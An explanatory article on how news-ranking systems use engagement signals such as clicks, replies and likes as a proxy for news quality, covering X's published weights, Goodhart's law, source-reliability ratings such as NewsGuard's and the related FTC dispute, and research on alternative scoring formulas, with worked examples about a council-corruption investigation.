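# Engagement as a Stand-in for News Quality in Ranking Systems

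## What is a proxy objective in news ranking?

News ranking is the automated ordering of news items for a particular reader or search. Social feeds, search engines and news aggregators (services such as Google News that gather stories from many publishers) rank news because far more items appear each day than anyone could look at. A ranking system needs a number to sort by, but nothing directly measures how important, accurate or well reported a story is. Designers therefore use things that software can record or predict, most often whether readers click, like, reply, share, stay or leave. A proxy objective is a quantity used this way in place of news quality, and it can be a good or bad substitute.

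In an invented example, three items compete for the top slot in a reader's feed. A local newspaper has spent four months on procurement records and can show that a councillor steered road-repair contracts to a brother's company. A man with a large following has posted that everyone on the council is a thief and that anyone who votes for them deserves the potholes. A website has published four sentences under the headline "She left her umbrella on the bus. What the driver did next will make your day". A newspaper editor would probably give the slot to the investigation, but the man's post will draw the most replies and the umbrella story the most clicks.

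### How a ranking system fills the slot

Companies divide up the work differently, but the published accounts describe the same basic steps: collect candidates, predict what the user would do with each, combine the predictions into a score, then filter and reorder.

Collecting comes first because a large platform can hold billions of items, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025), and no system can evaluate each one closely. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces the code that the social network X, formerly Twitter, released in 2025. When a user opens the main feed, that code gathers about 1,700 posts, some from accounts the user follows and the rest from strangers whose posts match the user's apparent interests. Facebook's main feed starts with posts from friends, groups and followed pages, and a lightweight model cuts the pool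 to about 500, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026. The council investigation can drop out at this stage, for instance if the reader follows neither the newspaper nor anyone who shared the story.

For each surviving candidate, models then estimate how likely this reader is to take various actions. An engagement signal is a recorded action, such as a click, like, reply, share or time spent, that the ranking system counts or predicts. X's description of its code, updated in May 2026, lists fifteen such actions, including replying, reposting, lingering on a post, and blocking its author. Meta also predicts whether a user will scroll past a post, and how long someone who follows a link will stay on the outside website. The models learn to make these predictions from past behaviour. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a 2023 essay from the Knight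 First Amendment Institute, reduces their logic to the question of how similar users engaged with similar posts.

The predictions then have to become a single number, the ranking score. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, found the same basic formula in all the major news and social media recommenders with public documentation. It is a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(share) + …

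Each P is the predicted probability that this reader takes the action, and each w is the weight designers give that action. Weights can be negative, as they are at X for blocking and reporting. The table below shows the formula applied to the three items, with made-up numbers and only two actions. A click always has a weight of 1, and a reply has either 1 or 10.

| Item | Clicks per 1,000 readers | Replies per 1,000 readers | Score if a reply counts 1 | Score if a reply counts 10 |
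|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council investigation | 8 | 1 | 9 | 18 |
| Provocative post | 5 | 9 | 14 | 95 |
| Feel-good headline | 30 | 1 | 31 | 40 |

The reply weight determines whether the headline or the post ranks first. The investigation comes last both times, and no positive weights on clicks and replies could put it first, since the headline draws as many replies and more clicks. It could rank first only if the formula included something besides these two actions, as real formulas do. Thorburn and colleagues stress that no platform ranks on engagement alone, and give the example of a penalty for items that are probably low-quality news. Meta also surveys users on whether a post was "worth your time", predicts the answers for other posts, and includes those predictions in its ranking formula.

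The last step is to filter and reorder the posts. X's system removes posts that the user has already seen, posts from muted accounts, and spam, and it lowers the scores of authors who would otherwise appear repeatedly. Meta breaks up runs of the same type of post. Bekavac and Mayer found that X filters posts before ranking as well as after, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute puts the removal of forbidden content at the very start.

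### What the system has to go on

A search engine starts with the reader's words. Someone who types "council road contracts" has already ruled out the umbrella story. Google lists the query's words among its main search signals, along with the relevance and usability of pages, the expertise of sources, and the user's location and settings.

A social feed has no search query, so the system uses the reader's followed accounts and past behaviour to guess what they would like to see that day. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay points out that this leaves the platform with almost complete control over what to recommend, whereas a search term constrains a search engine. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, argue that many of the problems with recommenders ease when users express their intent clearly, and that the worst side effects often come from passive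 designs such as the endlessly scrolling feed.

News aggregators vary in how they choose stories, even within one company. Google's Top Stories depend on language and location but are otherwise the same for everybody, and Google selects them primarily by what publishers are writing about. The "For you" section of Google News is personalised by interests that readers have specified or that Google has inferred from their past activity. Discover, which shows articles in Google's mobile app, works much more like a social feed. Google presented it in 2018 in *Discover new information and inspiration with Search, no query required*. According to Google, its personalised recommendations draw on saved searches, browsing history and other activity.

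A proxy does not have to measure engagement. One of the ranking factors in Google's Top Stories is what Google calls prominence, a way to identify noteworthy events. Prominence depends on whether news sources are covering a story heavily and featuring it high on their sites, whether other sources cite it, and whether it contains significant original reporting. On the morning the council investigation comes out, only one newspaper has the story, so it may start low despite its importance unless the credit for original reporting makes up for the lack of coverage and citations elsewhere.

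### Target, proxy objective and misspecification

A proxy objective is the measurable quantity that a ranking system maximises in place of its target, which is whatever people want the ranking to deliver. Here the target is high-quality news, a term that itself needs defining. Choosing a proxy means translating an idea into data. *Beyond Engagement*, written by the non-profit Partnership on AI after a 2020 workshop on recommenders, reports that early news recommenders translated "valuable to user" as "user clicked on the headline". It adds that clickbait "lives entirely in the difference between user value and user clicks".

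Misspecification is a difference between the proxy objective and the target that remains even when the system predicts and maximises the proxy perfectly. A click-maximising system that correctly predicted every reader's clicks would still put the umbrella headline on top, because people do click on it. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023), a note by an economist who had worked inside the platforms, compares the situation to a market where shoppers choose apples only by how they look, so growers would supply good-looking apples with little taste. Looks are a fair guide to a joke or a photograph, which people can judge on the spot, but a poor guide to a claim that a councillor rigged a contract, which nobody can check when deciding whether to click.

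Whether an objective is misspecified depends on the target, and a platform's target may not be news quality. According to Cunningham, platform executives care most about long-run retention, meaning whether users are still coming back months later, and would give up a good deal of engagement to get it. A feed could serve that goal well and still be badly misspecified for delivering good journalism.

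Two other failures can produce the same bad ranking and need different repairs. One is poor prediction, where the system wrongly estimates its own proxy. For example, people pay more attention to whatever is at the top of a feed. If the umbrella website's stories were in first place all last week, some of their clicks came from the position, and a model that does not correct for this will predict too many clicks on the site's next headline. Better data and better models can fix that. Prediction is still hard. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay puts the chance that a user engages with a recommended post below 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok, and attributes this to the unpredictability of people. But a model that assigns a probability of 1% to posts that one reader in a hundred clicks is accurate, and the essay considers the systems accurate in the aggregate.

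The other failure is fraud. If the website's owner pays for ten thousand automated visits, the click count no longer records what readers did. The remedy is detection, which platforms invest in. Thorburn and colleagues note that most platforms have policies to filter out coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which a network of accounts acts together while hiding who is behind it.

Even with no bots and perfect forecasts, the umbrella headline would still outrank the investigation, because thirty in a thousand real people want to know what the driver did. Better prediction might make things worse, since the system would more reliably find each reader's equivalent of the umbrella story.

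### Goodhart's law

This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In a 1975 article on monetary policy in the United Kingdom, Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. For example, a measure of the money supply may track the economy well until the authorities start to use it to guide policy. The popular wording comes from a 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who drew on a chapter by Keith Hoskin and wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Here, "target" means the proxy objective, not the outcome people originally wanted. Versions of a similar idea, Campbell's law, go back to 1969. It holds that a social indicator becomes more open to corruption the more decisions depend on it.

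Partnership on AI applies Goodhart's law to recommenders, saying that using a metric as a goal changes what the metric means. Misspecification alone would put the feel-good headline above the investigation on the first day of a click-based ranking, before any publisher had reacted. Goodhart's law describes what happens over the following months, as publishers see which stories rank well and write more like them, so that a click indicates even less about a story than it used to. Changes in publishers' behaviour account for only some of the ways a proxy can diverge from its target.

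### Why platforms use engagement anyway

Designers of recommender systems tried ratings before engagement. In the 1990s, GroupLens, one of the earliest such systems, helped people navigate the discussion forum Usenet and asked them to rate posts with a single keystroke. Netflix began with star ratings. But most people would not rate everything they read or watched, as Partnership on AI recounts, so designers turned to behaviour. By the mid-2000s, Google News was using readers' click histories to personalise what it showed them.

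Behavioural data is plentiful because users produce it without extra effort. YouTube's engineers explained in 2016 that they trained their model on what people watched, rather than on thumbs up or survey answers, because they had orders of magnitude more data on watching. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a person who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years and skips half of the videos, which average 20 seconds. That person leaves a record of more than half a million videos. Surveys cannot collect nearly as much data, and people who see too many of them stop answering.

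Behaviour also provides immediate feedback. A platform may want advertising revenue, contented users and perhaps a healthier public life, but none of these goals helps a system decide which post to show one person at a given moment. Readers react to each post within seconds, and the system can learn from their reactions at once.

The commercial case for ranking by engagement is that it keeps users coming back. Returning users see more advertisements or keep paying, and their comments give other people a reason to return. Cunningham reports that users with engagement-ranked feeds are more likely to be on the platform on a given day than users with chronological feeds (posts from followed accounts, newest first), typically by 1% to 9% in the long term, and that they spend 10% to 99% more time there. These ranges come mostly from internal company experiments, so outsiders cannot check them all.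 In one large published test, Meta gave some users chronological feeds for three months in 2020, and their time fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. The results did not include the effect on daily use. Netflix has also reported that increases in viewing time correlate strongly with members staying subscribed. The argument does not depend on advertising. Partnership on AI notes that engagement dominates recommendations even at public-interest news organisations like the BBC, because a service that nobody engages with has no users.

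Platforms also use proxies for engineering and political reasons. Predicting clicks is a well-defined problem on which engineers can verify their progress, while judging quality is open-ended and invites accusations of bias. Cunningham writes that Facebook faced such accusations in 2016 for using human judgment in its list of trending topics, and afterwards shut down many projects that relied on such judgment. In 2020, engineers on its News Feed were told to avoid words such as "trust" and "quality" and to speak of user preferences instead.

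Platforms test whether their proxy serves their own goals by changing the ranking for a random group of users and counting how many keep coming back. Such a test can expose clickbait that disappoints people and drives them away. It is much less useful for measuring the value of the council investigation. If the story leads to honest road contracts, everyone in town gains, including people who never saw it and people who do not use the platform. When an effect reaches both groups in an experiment equally, comparing the groups cannot detect it, however long the experiment runs. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay makes this point about harms to society, but it applies to benefits too.

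## What is news quality, and can it be measured?

A story can deserve the top slot because of what happened or because of how well someone reported it. Newsworthiness is the degree to which an event deserves coverage or prominence by editorial standards. Quality of reporting depends on how well the journalist found out what happened and explained it. Corruption on a council is newsworthy, but someone who just posts that every member is a thief has done no reporting. A newspaper could also interview the bus driver, the passenger and three witnesses about the passenger's lost umbrella and get every detail right, but the story would hardly matter.

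### What editors look for

Much of the research on newsworthiness goes back to *The Structure of Foreign News* (1965), by the peace researchers Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge. They proposed twelve factors, now usually called news values, that make an event more likely to become news. For example, it helps if the event is large, unexpected, easy to interpret, culturally close to the audience, bad, or connected with powerful countries or people. Galtung and Ruge checked some of the factors against four Norwegian newspapers' coverage of crises in Congo, Cuba and Cyprus. They also suggested that the factors add up, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. A feed that ranks items by a weighted sum works in roughly the same way, though with different inputs.

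The list describes editors' habits, which its creators recommended that newspapers counteract by publishing more about long-term developments, distant cultures and ordinary people. A model might therefore predict editors' choices perfectly and still be poor at identifying what deserves coverage.

Tony Harcup and Deirdre O'Neill revised the list in 2001, after examining more than 1,200 stories in three British national newspapers. Their version added entertainment, celebrity and good news. A second revision, in 2017, has fifteen values, including conflict, surprise, bad news, exclusivity, relevance, magnitude and "shareability", which means that journalists expect a story to do well on social media.

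When editors judge a story's shareability, they are predicting engagement, as a ranking model does. Some of the other news values also attract clicks. Claire Robertson and colleagues showed this for bad news in 2023, using headline tests from Upworthy, a website known for headlines like the one about the umbrella. Each extra negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by about 2.3%. The tests compared different headlines for the same story, so the difference came from the wording, not the events. On conflict, *Algorithms & Quality News*, an overview from the Center for News, Technology & Innovation, cites research suggesting that emotional language and hostility towards opposing groups are more likely to spread on social media.

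Engagement and newsworthiness partly overlap. By Harcup and O'Neill's list, the umbrella story has surprise and good news, and the provocative post has conflict and powerful people. The investigation has bad news, but much of the case for ranking it first rests on its relevance and magnitude, which are hard to judge while scrolling.

### What makes reporting good

There is no agreed definition of good reporting. CNTI notes that "quality" means different things to academics, publishers and the public, and that broadsheet newspapers and public broadcasters once used the word to set themselves apart from tabloids and commercial channels. Still, definitions often include accuracy, original reporting, depth, independence from the people in the story, and willingness to correct errors.

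These qualities can conflict. Suppose the council answers the investigation with a press release, and a rival website rewrites it within the hour. The rewrite is accurate because it reports only what the council said, but it contains no original reporting and relies entirely on the people under suspicion. The investigation is original and deep, but one of its hundreds of factual claims, the value of a contract, is wrong and has to be corrected the next day. A score based mainly on accuracy could rank the rewrite first, while one that favoured original reporting would rank the investigation first. The correction is also ambiguous, since it is evidence of both a mistake and an honest newsroom.

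Anyone who wants a single quality score has to decide how much each dimension counts. That is an editorial judgment, and CNTI warns that if governments make it, they can become arbiters of what appears online.

### Construct validity

Social scientists have long had to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or social class, which they call constructs. A measure has construct validity if it captures the construct it is meant to measure. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought this tradition to computing in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). They argue that many harms from automated systems come from a mismatch between a construct, such as a defendant's risk of reoffending, and the data used to measure it. They also set out several tests that a measure should pass.

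*Quality-aware News Recommendation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a recommender meant to avoid clickbait. It defines a story's quality by how long people stay on it after clicking. The formula takes the base-2 logarithm of one plus the reading time, rounds it down, and averages the results over all clicks. If the time is in seconds, a ten-second visit counts as 3 and a five-minute visit as 8.

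Reading time has reasonable face validity, meaning that it looks like a plausible measure of news quality, because people who feel cheated by a headline tend to leave quickly. Its content validity, or how fully it covers the concept, is poor. It doesn't account for accuracy, so a gripping false story can score as well as a gripping true one. Discriminant validity is the degree to which a measure leaves out things it should not capture. Longer articles take longer to read, so reading time partly reflects length. Convergent validity is the degree to which a measure agrees with other measures of the same concept, such as editors' judgments.

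Wu and colleagues report that their system improved the quality of its recommendations. On data from Microsoft News, the average score of the top five stories was 6.84, compared with 6.78 for the best earlier method, and stories from the bottom 5% appeared in the top five about a quarter less often. But those figures use the same reading-time score that the system was trained to raise. They are good evidence that it recommended stories people kept reading, but they show that those stories were better journalism only if the score is a valid measure of quality.

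### How organisations rate news sources

The usual alternative is to ask trained people to judge quality. They cannot read everything, so they mostly use source ratings, which score the reliability of a whole outlet or web domain rather than a single article.

NewsGuard, a New York company founded in 2018, employs journalists to rate websites. Its *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, updated in April 2026, lists nine criteria that total 100 points.

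| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| No significant level of false or seriously misleading content | 22 |
| Responsible gathering and presentation of information | 18 |
| Effective correction of errors | 12.5 |
| Responsible handling of news and opinion | 12.5 |
| No deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Disclosure of ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Clear labelling of advertising | 7.5 |
| Disclosure of who is in charge and of conflicts of interest | 5 |
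| Names of authors, with contact or biographical details | 5 |

Each criterion is pass or fail. NewsGuard concedes that this can make scores less precise, but considers partial credit unworkable when people have to rate thousands of sites. It asks publishers for comment before it fails them on a criterion, and explains each decision in a public report.

Some of the criteria are proxies themselves. To meet the corrections criterion, an established site generally needs to have published at least one correction in the past year. A two-person newspaper that made no mistakes worth correcting can therefore lose 12.5 points, just like a site that quietly deletes its errors.

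The main dividing line is 60 points. NewsGuard's *Note to Users* explains that sites used to get a green icon at 60 or above and a red one below, before the company switched to showing the number. Researchers often use the same line to define a low-quality source, meaning an outlet that falls below a particular rating's reliability threshold. Scoring near that line can produce odd results. A site that failed only the two heaviest criteria, on falsehood and responsible reporting, would score exactly 60 and count as "Credible with Exceptions", though in practice it would probably fail on corrections too and drop to 47.5. An accurate newspaper that published no corrections, mixed news with opinion, and failed to name its owner, editor and reporters would score 57.5.

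Media Bias/Fact Check, another widely used rater, uses a different formula. According to its *Methodology*, the factual score is a weighted average of failed fact checks (40%), sourcing (25%), transparency (25%) and one-sidedness (10%). Each part is scored from 0 to 10, and lower is better. Reviewers read at least ten headlines and five full stories, and one primary editor makes the final decision.

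The fact-check component counts failures over five years, and ten or more uncorrected failures get the worst score. The count is not adjusted for how much an outlet publishes. A large national outlet gives fact-checkers far more to examine than a village website does, although reviewers also look for misinformation on their own.

Media Bias Fact Check also publishes a credibility rating, which combines the factual score with points for political neutrality and for traffic and longevity. This rating is a problem for studies of whether popular news is good, because it already includes popularity, which the factual score does not.

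### Do the raters agree?

If these rating methods were arbitrary, their results should differ widely. In a 2023 paper in *PNAS Nexus*, Hause Lin and colleagues compared six sets of expert ratings of news domains, including those of NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, and found that the sets generally correlated highly. They then filled in missing values statistically and combined the sets into a single score for each of 11,520 domains.

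Raters who use different methods mostly put the same sites near the top and bottom, which is evidence of convergent validity. They may still share blind spots, since they tend to come from similar professional backgrounds and can draw on the same fact checks.

A high correlation across thousands of domains also mostly shows that experts can tell hoax sites from established newspapers. It is weaker evidence that they can rank one decent newspaper above another. NewsGuard's *Pennsylvania News Integrity Report* found 70% of the state's outlets highly credible, with an average score of 93.4. Scores this close to the maximum leave little room to distinguish excellent outlets from those that are only careful.

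Combining ratings also makes them harder to interpret. Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook*, use Lin's composite and point out that it does not correspond to any one dimension of quality. A low score could come from publishing falsehoods or from poor transparency, and the number alone does not show which. The method of combining ratings can also erase differences between sites. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores*, which also merges lists, uses a scale from zero to one and gives all 233 domains on an Italian fact-checker's blacklist a zero.

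### What a source rating misses

An outlet's score applies to everything it publishes, so a local newspaper's score of 90 covers both its four-month investigation and its horoscope. Ad Fontes Media avoids part of this problem by having several analysts rate each individual article or episode, which takes considerable work. It had rated 82,300 items by December 2024, according to its *Content Analysis Methodology Paper*, or about 20 for each of roughly 4,000 publications, podcasts and television shows. These ratings can make an outlet's average score more accurate, but a ranking system would still need a score for each new story.

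Many outlets have no rating at all. Microsoft's guidance for teachers says that a site without a NewsGuard rating is not necessarily bad and may just have a small audience. NewsGuard's coverage has since grown to more than 35,000 publishers, by its own count, but raters still have to find a new site before they can assess it. Fraxanet and colleagues found composite scores for only 1,586 of the 2,629 domains that Americans viewed most on Facebook, or 60%. Many of the rest were shops, meme pages and other sites that publish no news. Ranking systems that treat unrated sites as bad will demote new and local publishers, while those that treat them as neutral will let new hoax sites avoid a penalty.

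Reliability is also different from importance. A site could report celebrity birthdays accurately, label its advertisements, name its owners and get 100 points from NewsGuard. NewsGuard gives no points for finding out that a councillor rigged a contract. Its criteria reward original reporting only indirectly, by favouring sites that use first-hand sources and credit other publishers' work.

### The political dispute

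In the United States, right-leaning outlets tend to receive lower ratings, and conservatives have accused the raters of bias. *NewsGuard Ratings System STILL Heavily Biased in Favor of Left-Wing Media Outlets* (Vazquez, 2023) calculated that liberal outlets scored 25 points higher on average. NewsGuard has offered its data to AI companies since 2023. *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models* (Sibarium, 2026) objects that NewsGuard rates Chinese propaganda as more reliable than many American news sources.

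An average gap does not show bias by itself, because outlets on one side might publish more falsehoods. Media Bias Fact Check's *About This Data* attributes its own gap to partisan disinformation networks, anti-science positions, and the selection of sites that people submit for review. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues compared Twitter users who had shared pro-Trump or pro-Biden hashtags before the 2020 election. The pro-Trump users shared far more links to low-quality sites, even when the quality ratings came from politically balanced groups of ordinary people or from Republicans alone. This makes it hard to attribute the whole gap to liberal raters, but it does not show that 25 points is the right size or that NewsGuard has rated any particular outlet fairly.

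The argument has since moved to the courts. In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, demanded NewsGuard's records going back to 2018. The commission was investigating whether advertising agencies had illegally agreed to withhold advertisements from certain publishers. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had earlier accused NewsGuard of leading "collusive ad-boycotts" against conservative and independent media. According to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*, NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages, then sued in February 2026, alleging retaliation for its journalism. The lawsuit also challenged a merger condition, which NewsGuard (2026) called a "blacklist", that effectively stopped the advertising group Omnicom from using NewsGuard's services.

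In March 2026, Ferguson rejected the charge of retaliation in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*. He wrote that the FTC had sent similar demands to many other organisations and that NewsGuard had not shown any change in what it published as a result.

In April the FTC settled with three more agencies, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu. The order covering WPP, *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026), bars the agency from directing advertising based on "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics" set by a third party, unless an advertiser expressly asks for it. WPP admitted no wrongdoing. Havas later accepted similar terms, so such orders now cover all of the "Big Six" agencies.

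The FTC dropped its demand for records the day after it filed the April settlements, saying they had resolved the matter. NewsGuard replied that the settlements had made the harm worse. A federal judge denied NewsGuard a preliminary injunction because it had not shown irreparable harm, and NewsGuard appealed. MLex's *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe* (2026) reports that NewsGuard set out its case in June. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that by early October the appeal judges had questioned its lawyer about the harm it had suffered. News reports up to early December showed no ruling. The orders bind advertising agencies and do not stop a social feed or search engine from using source ratings, but a platform that uses such ratings can expect political opposition.

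### Ratings as a research tool

Researchers use source ratings anyway, because few other measures can cover millions of links. Media Bias Fact Check cites a 2026 count of 372 scholarly papers in which its ratings appear, 263 of them related to misinformation. Most studies of quality in ranking match each link to its domain, look up the domain's score, and average the scores of whatever people saw or clicked. Fraxanet and colleagues do this with four years of Facebook data, and avoid claims about individual articles.

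Such an average is itself a proxy for news quality. It falls when a feed replaces a respected newspaper with a hoax site, but it does not change when the feed replaces the newspaper's investigation of a council with the same newspaper's horoscope.

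## How do social feeds turn engagement into a score?

X offers the clearest view of how a social feed calculates its ranking score, because the company has published ranking code several times since 2023 and added its working weights in August 2026. The models and weights have changed, but the score is still a weighted sum of predicted actions:

S = Σ w·p

Here p is the predicted probability of an action, w is its weight, and Σ means adding the products for all actions. The formula has no term for accuracy or importance, so they can affect the score only by changing how people are likely to react.

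### The 2023 weights

X, then still called Twitter, first released its code in March 2023. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, rebuilt its ranking system to experiment on it. The system's central neural network took in several thousand features of the user, the author, the post and past engagement, and predicted the probability of replies, reposts, likes and several other actions. A reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. One extra percentage point of reply probability therefore counted as much as 27 extra points of like probability.

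Some weights were much larger. According to the newsletter post *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*, a reply that the original poster engaged with had a weight of +75, and a report had a weight of about −369. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed the heavy weight on negative feedback because people can improve their feeds by marking what they do not want.

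The three items competing for the top slot in the reader's feed need new hypothetical probabilities here, because the main 2023 weights apply to replies, reposts and likes.

| Item | P(reply) | P(repost) | P(like) | Score with 2023 weights | Score with reply weight cut to 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council investigation | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Provocative post | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
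| Umbrella headline | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

The investigation's 2023 sum is 13.5 × 0.01 + 1.0 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.18. The provocative post gets 0.54 of its 0.56 from replies, while the headline gets two thirds of its score from reposts and likes.

If the other two weights stay as they are, the investigation never ranks first, however much a reply counts. The headline ranks first when a reply counts for less than about 3.3, and the provocative post ranks first above that. The investigation ranks second if a reply counts for less than 0.83 or more than 18.

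Changing the other weights does not put the investigation first either, as long as they are all positive. A blend of one fifth of the provocative post's probabilities and four fifths of the headline's has a 0.012 chance of a reply, 0.05 of a repost and 0.124 of a like, all higher than the investigation's. The blend therefore outscores the investigation under any positive weights. Its score is a weighted average of the other two posts' scores, so at least one of them must outscore the investigation too. A weighted sum favours posts with a high probability of one kind of engagement, and a post with middling probabilities can lose under every set of positive weights.

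### What changed in 2026

PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that X published the code for its rewritten ranking system on 20 January 2026. Ten days earlier, X's owner, Elon Musk, had promised to release the code and to repeat the release every four weeks. The new ranking model is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, and X adapted it from the openly released language model Grok-1. It uses a reader's history of likes, replies and shares to predict what the reader will do with each new post, rather than generate text.

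X says it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature", meaning its engineers no longer choose which facts about a post make it relevant. They still choose the weights used to add up the model's predictions. The model also scores each post without considering the other candidates, which keeps scores consistent and lets X reuse them. The investigation therefore gets the same predicted probabilities whether or not the candidates include three rewrites of it.

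X's description of the system in May 2026 gave the formula but not the values of the weights. X published those values on 13 August, according to Antipov (2026) in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"). Pensler writes in *Auf GitHub* that Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, presented the release as a way for outsiders to audit and criticise the code.

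The reply weight had fallen from 13.5 to 5.0. Li and Gao also found a weight of 5.0 on quotes, which are reposts with a comment added. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that traces the August code, gives weights of 0.5 for a like, 20 for copying a link and −234 for a report. It counts about sixty predictions that the model now makes for each post.

Cutting only the reply weight to 5.0 removes more than half of the provocative post's score, as the last column of the table shows, but does not change the order. An exception in the August code could raise that score again. When two people follow each other, a reply to an original post by one of them has a weight of 20 instead of 5. If the reader and the angry man follow each other, his post scores 0.82. Few newspapers follow their readers back, so the investigation would rarely get this bonus.

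In a long comment in the code, X's engineers explain that the weights multiply predicted probabilities for one viewer, not counts of past actions, and that rare actions need large weights to have any effect. The comment rejects the conclusion that one report cancels 468 likes, which many people reached by dividing the report weight of 234 by the like weight of 0.5. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of a report lowers a post's score by 0.023 points, slightly less than a 5% chance of a like raises it.

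X has continued to adjust the weights. Peter Mick, an X user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, lists five successive weights for "not interested" in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, from −43.2 in August to −55.72 after late November. The weight for a like has risen to 0.708. With that weight in the example, a reply at 5.0 and a repost still at 1.0, the headline's score rises to 0.19 and the investigation's only to 0.11. X has also begun to check whether its Grok model has labeled a post as fishing for replies. According to X's description, predicted replies to such posts do not count.

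### What happens after the sum

X then multiplies or moves some of the scores. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes these adjustments in the August code, several of which matter for news.

Posts from accounts the reader does not follow keep 75% of their score, as do replies and reposts from accounts the reader follows. If the reader follows the local newspaper but neither of the other two accounts, and the reply weight is 5.0, the provocative post drops to 0.17 and the headline to 0.12. The investigation is still last at 0.10, and it falls to 0.07 if the reader sees it only because a friend reposted it.

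Repeated posts by one author also lose points. The first post keeps its full score, the second 62.5%, the third about 44% and the fourth 34%, down to a minimum of 25%. The penalty affects newspapers more than people who post once a day. The investigation keeps only about a third of its score if three lighter stories from the same newspaper come ahead of it.

Another adjustment can help small publishers. In August, X could lift one little-seen post from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth or sixteenth place. Mick later said the limit is 50,000 followers, which would cover many local newspapers. Finally, X reorders the top candidates to reduce the number of similar posts.

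### TikTok's formula

The additive score is not peculiar to X, and Facebook's 2018 points system for reactions and comments had the same form. TikTok has not published its code, but in December 2021 Ben Smith of The New York Times described an internal document that explained the recommender to non-technical staff. It gave a simplified formula:

score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

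Each V is a weight, and E(playtime) is the time the system expects this person to spend watching. Smith's article did not give the values of the weights. According to the document, the real equation was much more complicated but followed the same logic.

TikTok's score has a separate term for expected viewing time because its users mostly watch, and many never comment. X has a similar term with a small weight, 0.004 for each second a reader is expected to spend on a post. At that rate, 125 seconds of expected reading add as much to the score as a like predicted with certainty did in August. A long investigation might gain a little from this, but only if people read it on X instead of following the link to the newspaper's site.

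### Any signal can replace any other

When a feed scores a post by adding up its expected reactions, a post that is likely to get few replies can make up for them with enough likes. Li and Gao call this engagement fungibility and argue that it helps posts that people react to without much thought. They class likes and reposts as fast reactions, because each takes one click, and replies and quotes as slow ones, because a person has to write something, though what they write may be an insult. They prove that any scoring rule with fixed exchange rates between the two kinds puts posts in the same order as some weighted sum. Changing the weights changes the rates, but one kind can still replace the other.

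They tested the idea on 40.3 million posts about the US election on X between May and November 2024. About 2.2% linked to news domains that they could label. Low-credibility posts linked to sites on a combined list of misinformation and low-rated outlets, and high-credibility posts linked to a hand-picked list of mainstream news organisations. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of all replies, reposts and quotes on low-credibility posts and 46.4% on high-credibility ones. These figures exclude likes, which were about equal for the two groups.

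A formula can use that difference. To see what other formulas would do, Li and Gao trained a small version of the 2023 ranking model to predict replies, reposts, likes and quotes. They used the published weights for the first three and chose a weight of 2.0 for quotes. Their simulation shows each post to a number of people proportional to its score, then draws reactions at random from the predicted probabilities. They set it up so that the number of replies matched the real data. They ran the simulation 100 times for each formula, with 2,500 posts of each kind, changing only the formula.

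Li and Gao's main outcome was what they call the gap, the average exposure of low-credibility posts minus that of high-credibility posts. They say the gap narrows when this number falls. Halving the reply weight raised the number slightly. They then tried 2,083 sets of weights, and 74.3% of them raised it. Ignoring likes and reposts lowered it a little. The best set lowered it considerably, but it put all the weight on quotes, which would produce a very different feed. X's August weights made no statistically significant difference to the gap.

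A threshold worked better. Li and Gao's preferred formula multiplies the ordinary score by a number between 0 and 1:

S′ = S × σ((S_slow − θ) / k)

S_slow is the part of the sum that comes from replies and quotes, θ is the threshold, and k sets how sharply the penalty begins. The function σ is close to 0 when S_slow is far below θ and close to 1 when it is far above, so likes can no longer fully make up for missing replies. In a simulation where a typical post got about 100 exposures, this formula lowered the gap by about 38 exposures per post.

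With the 2023 weights, θ = 0.1 and k = 0.05, the threshold cuts the umbrella headline's score from 0.20 to 0.07 and the investigation's from 0.18 to 0.12, which moves the investigation into second place. The provocative post stays at 0.56 because it attracts replies.

### How much the simulation shows

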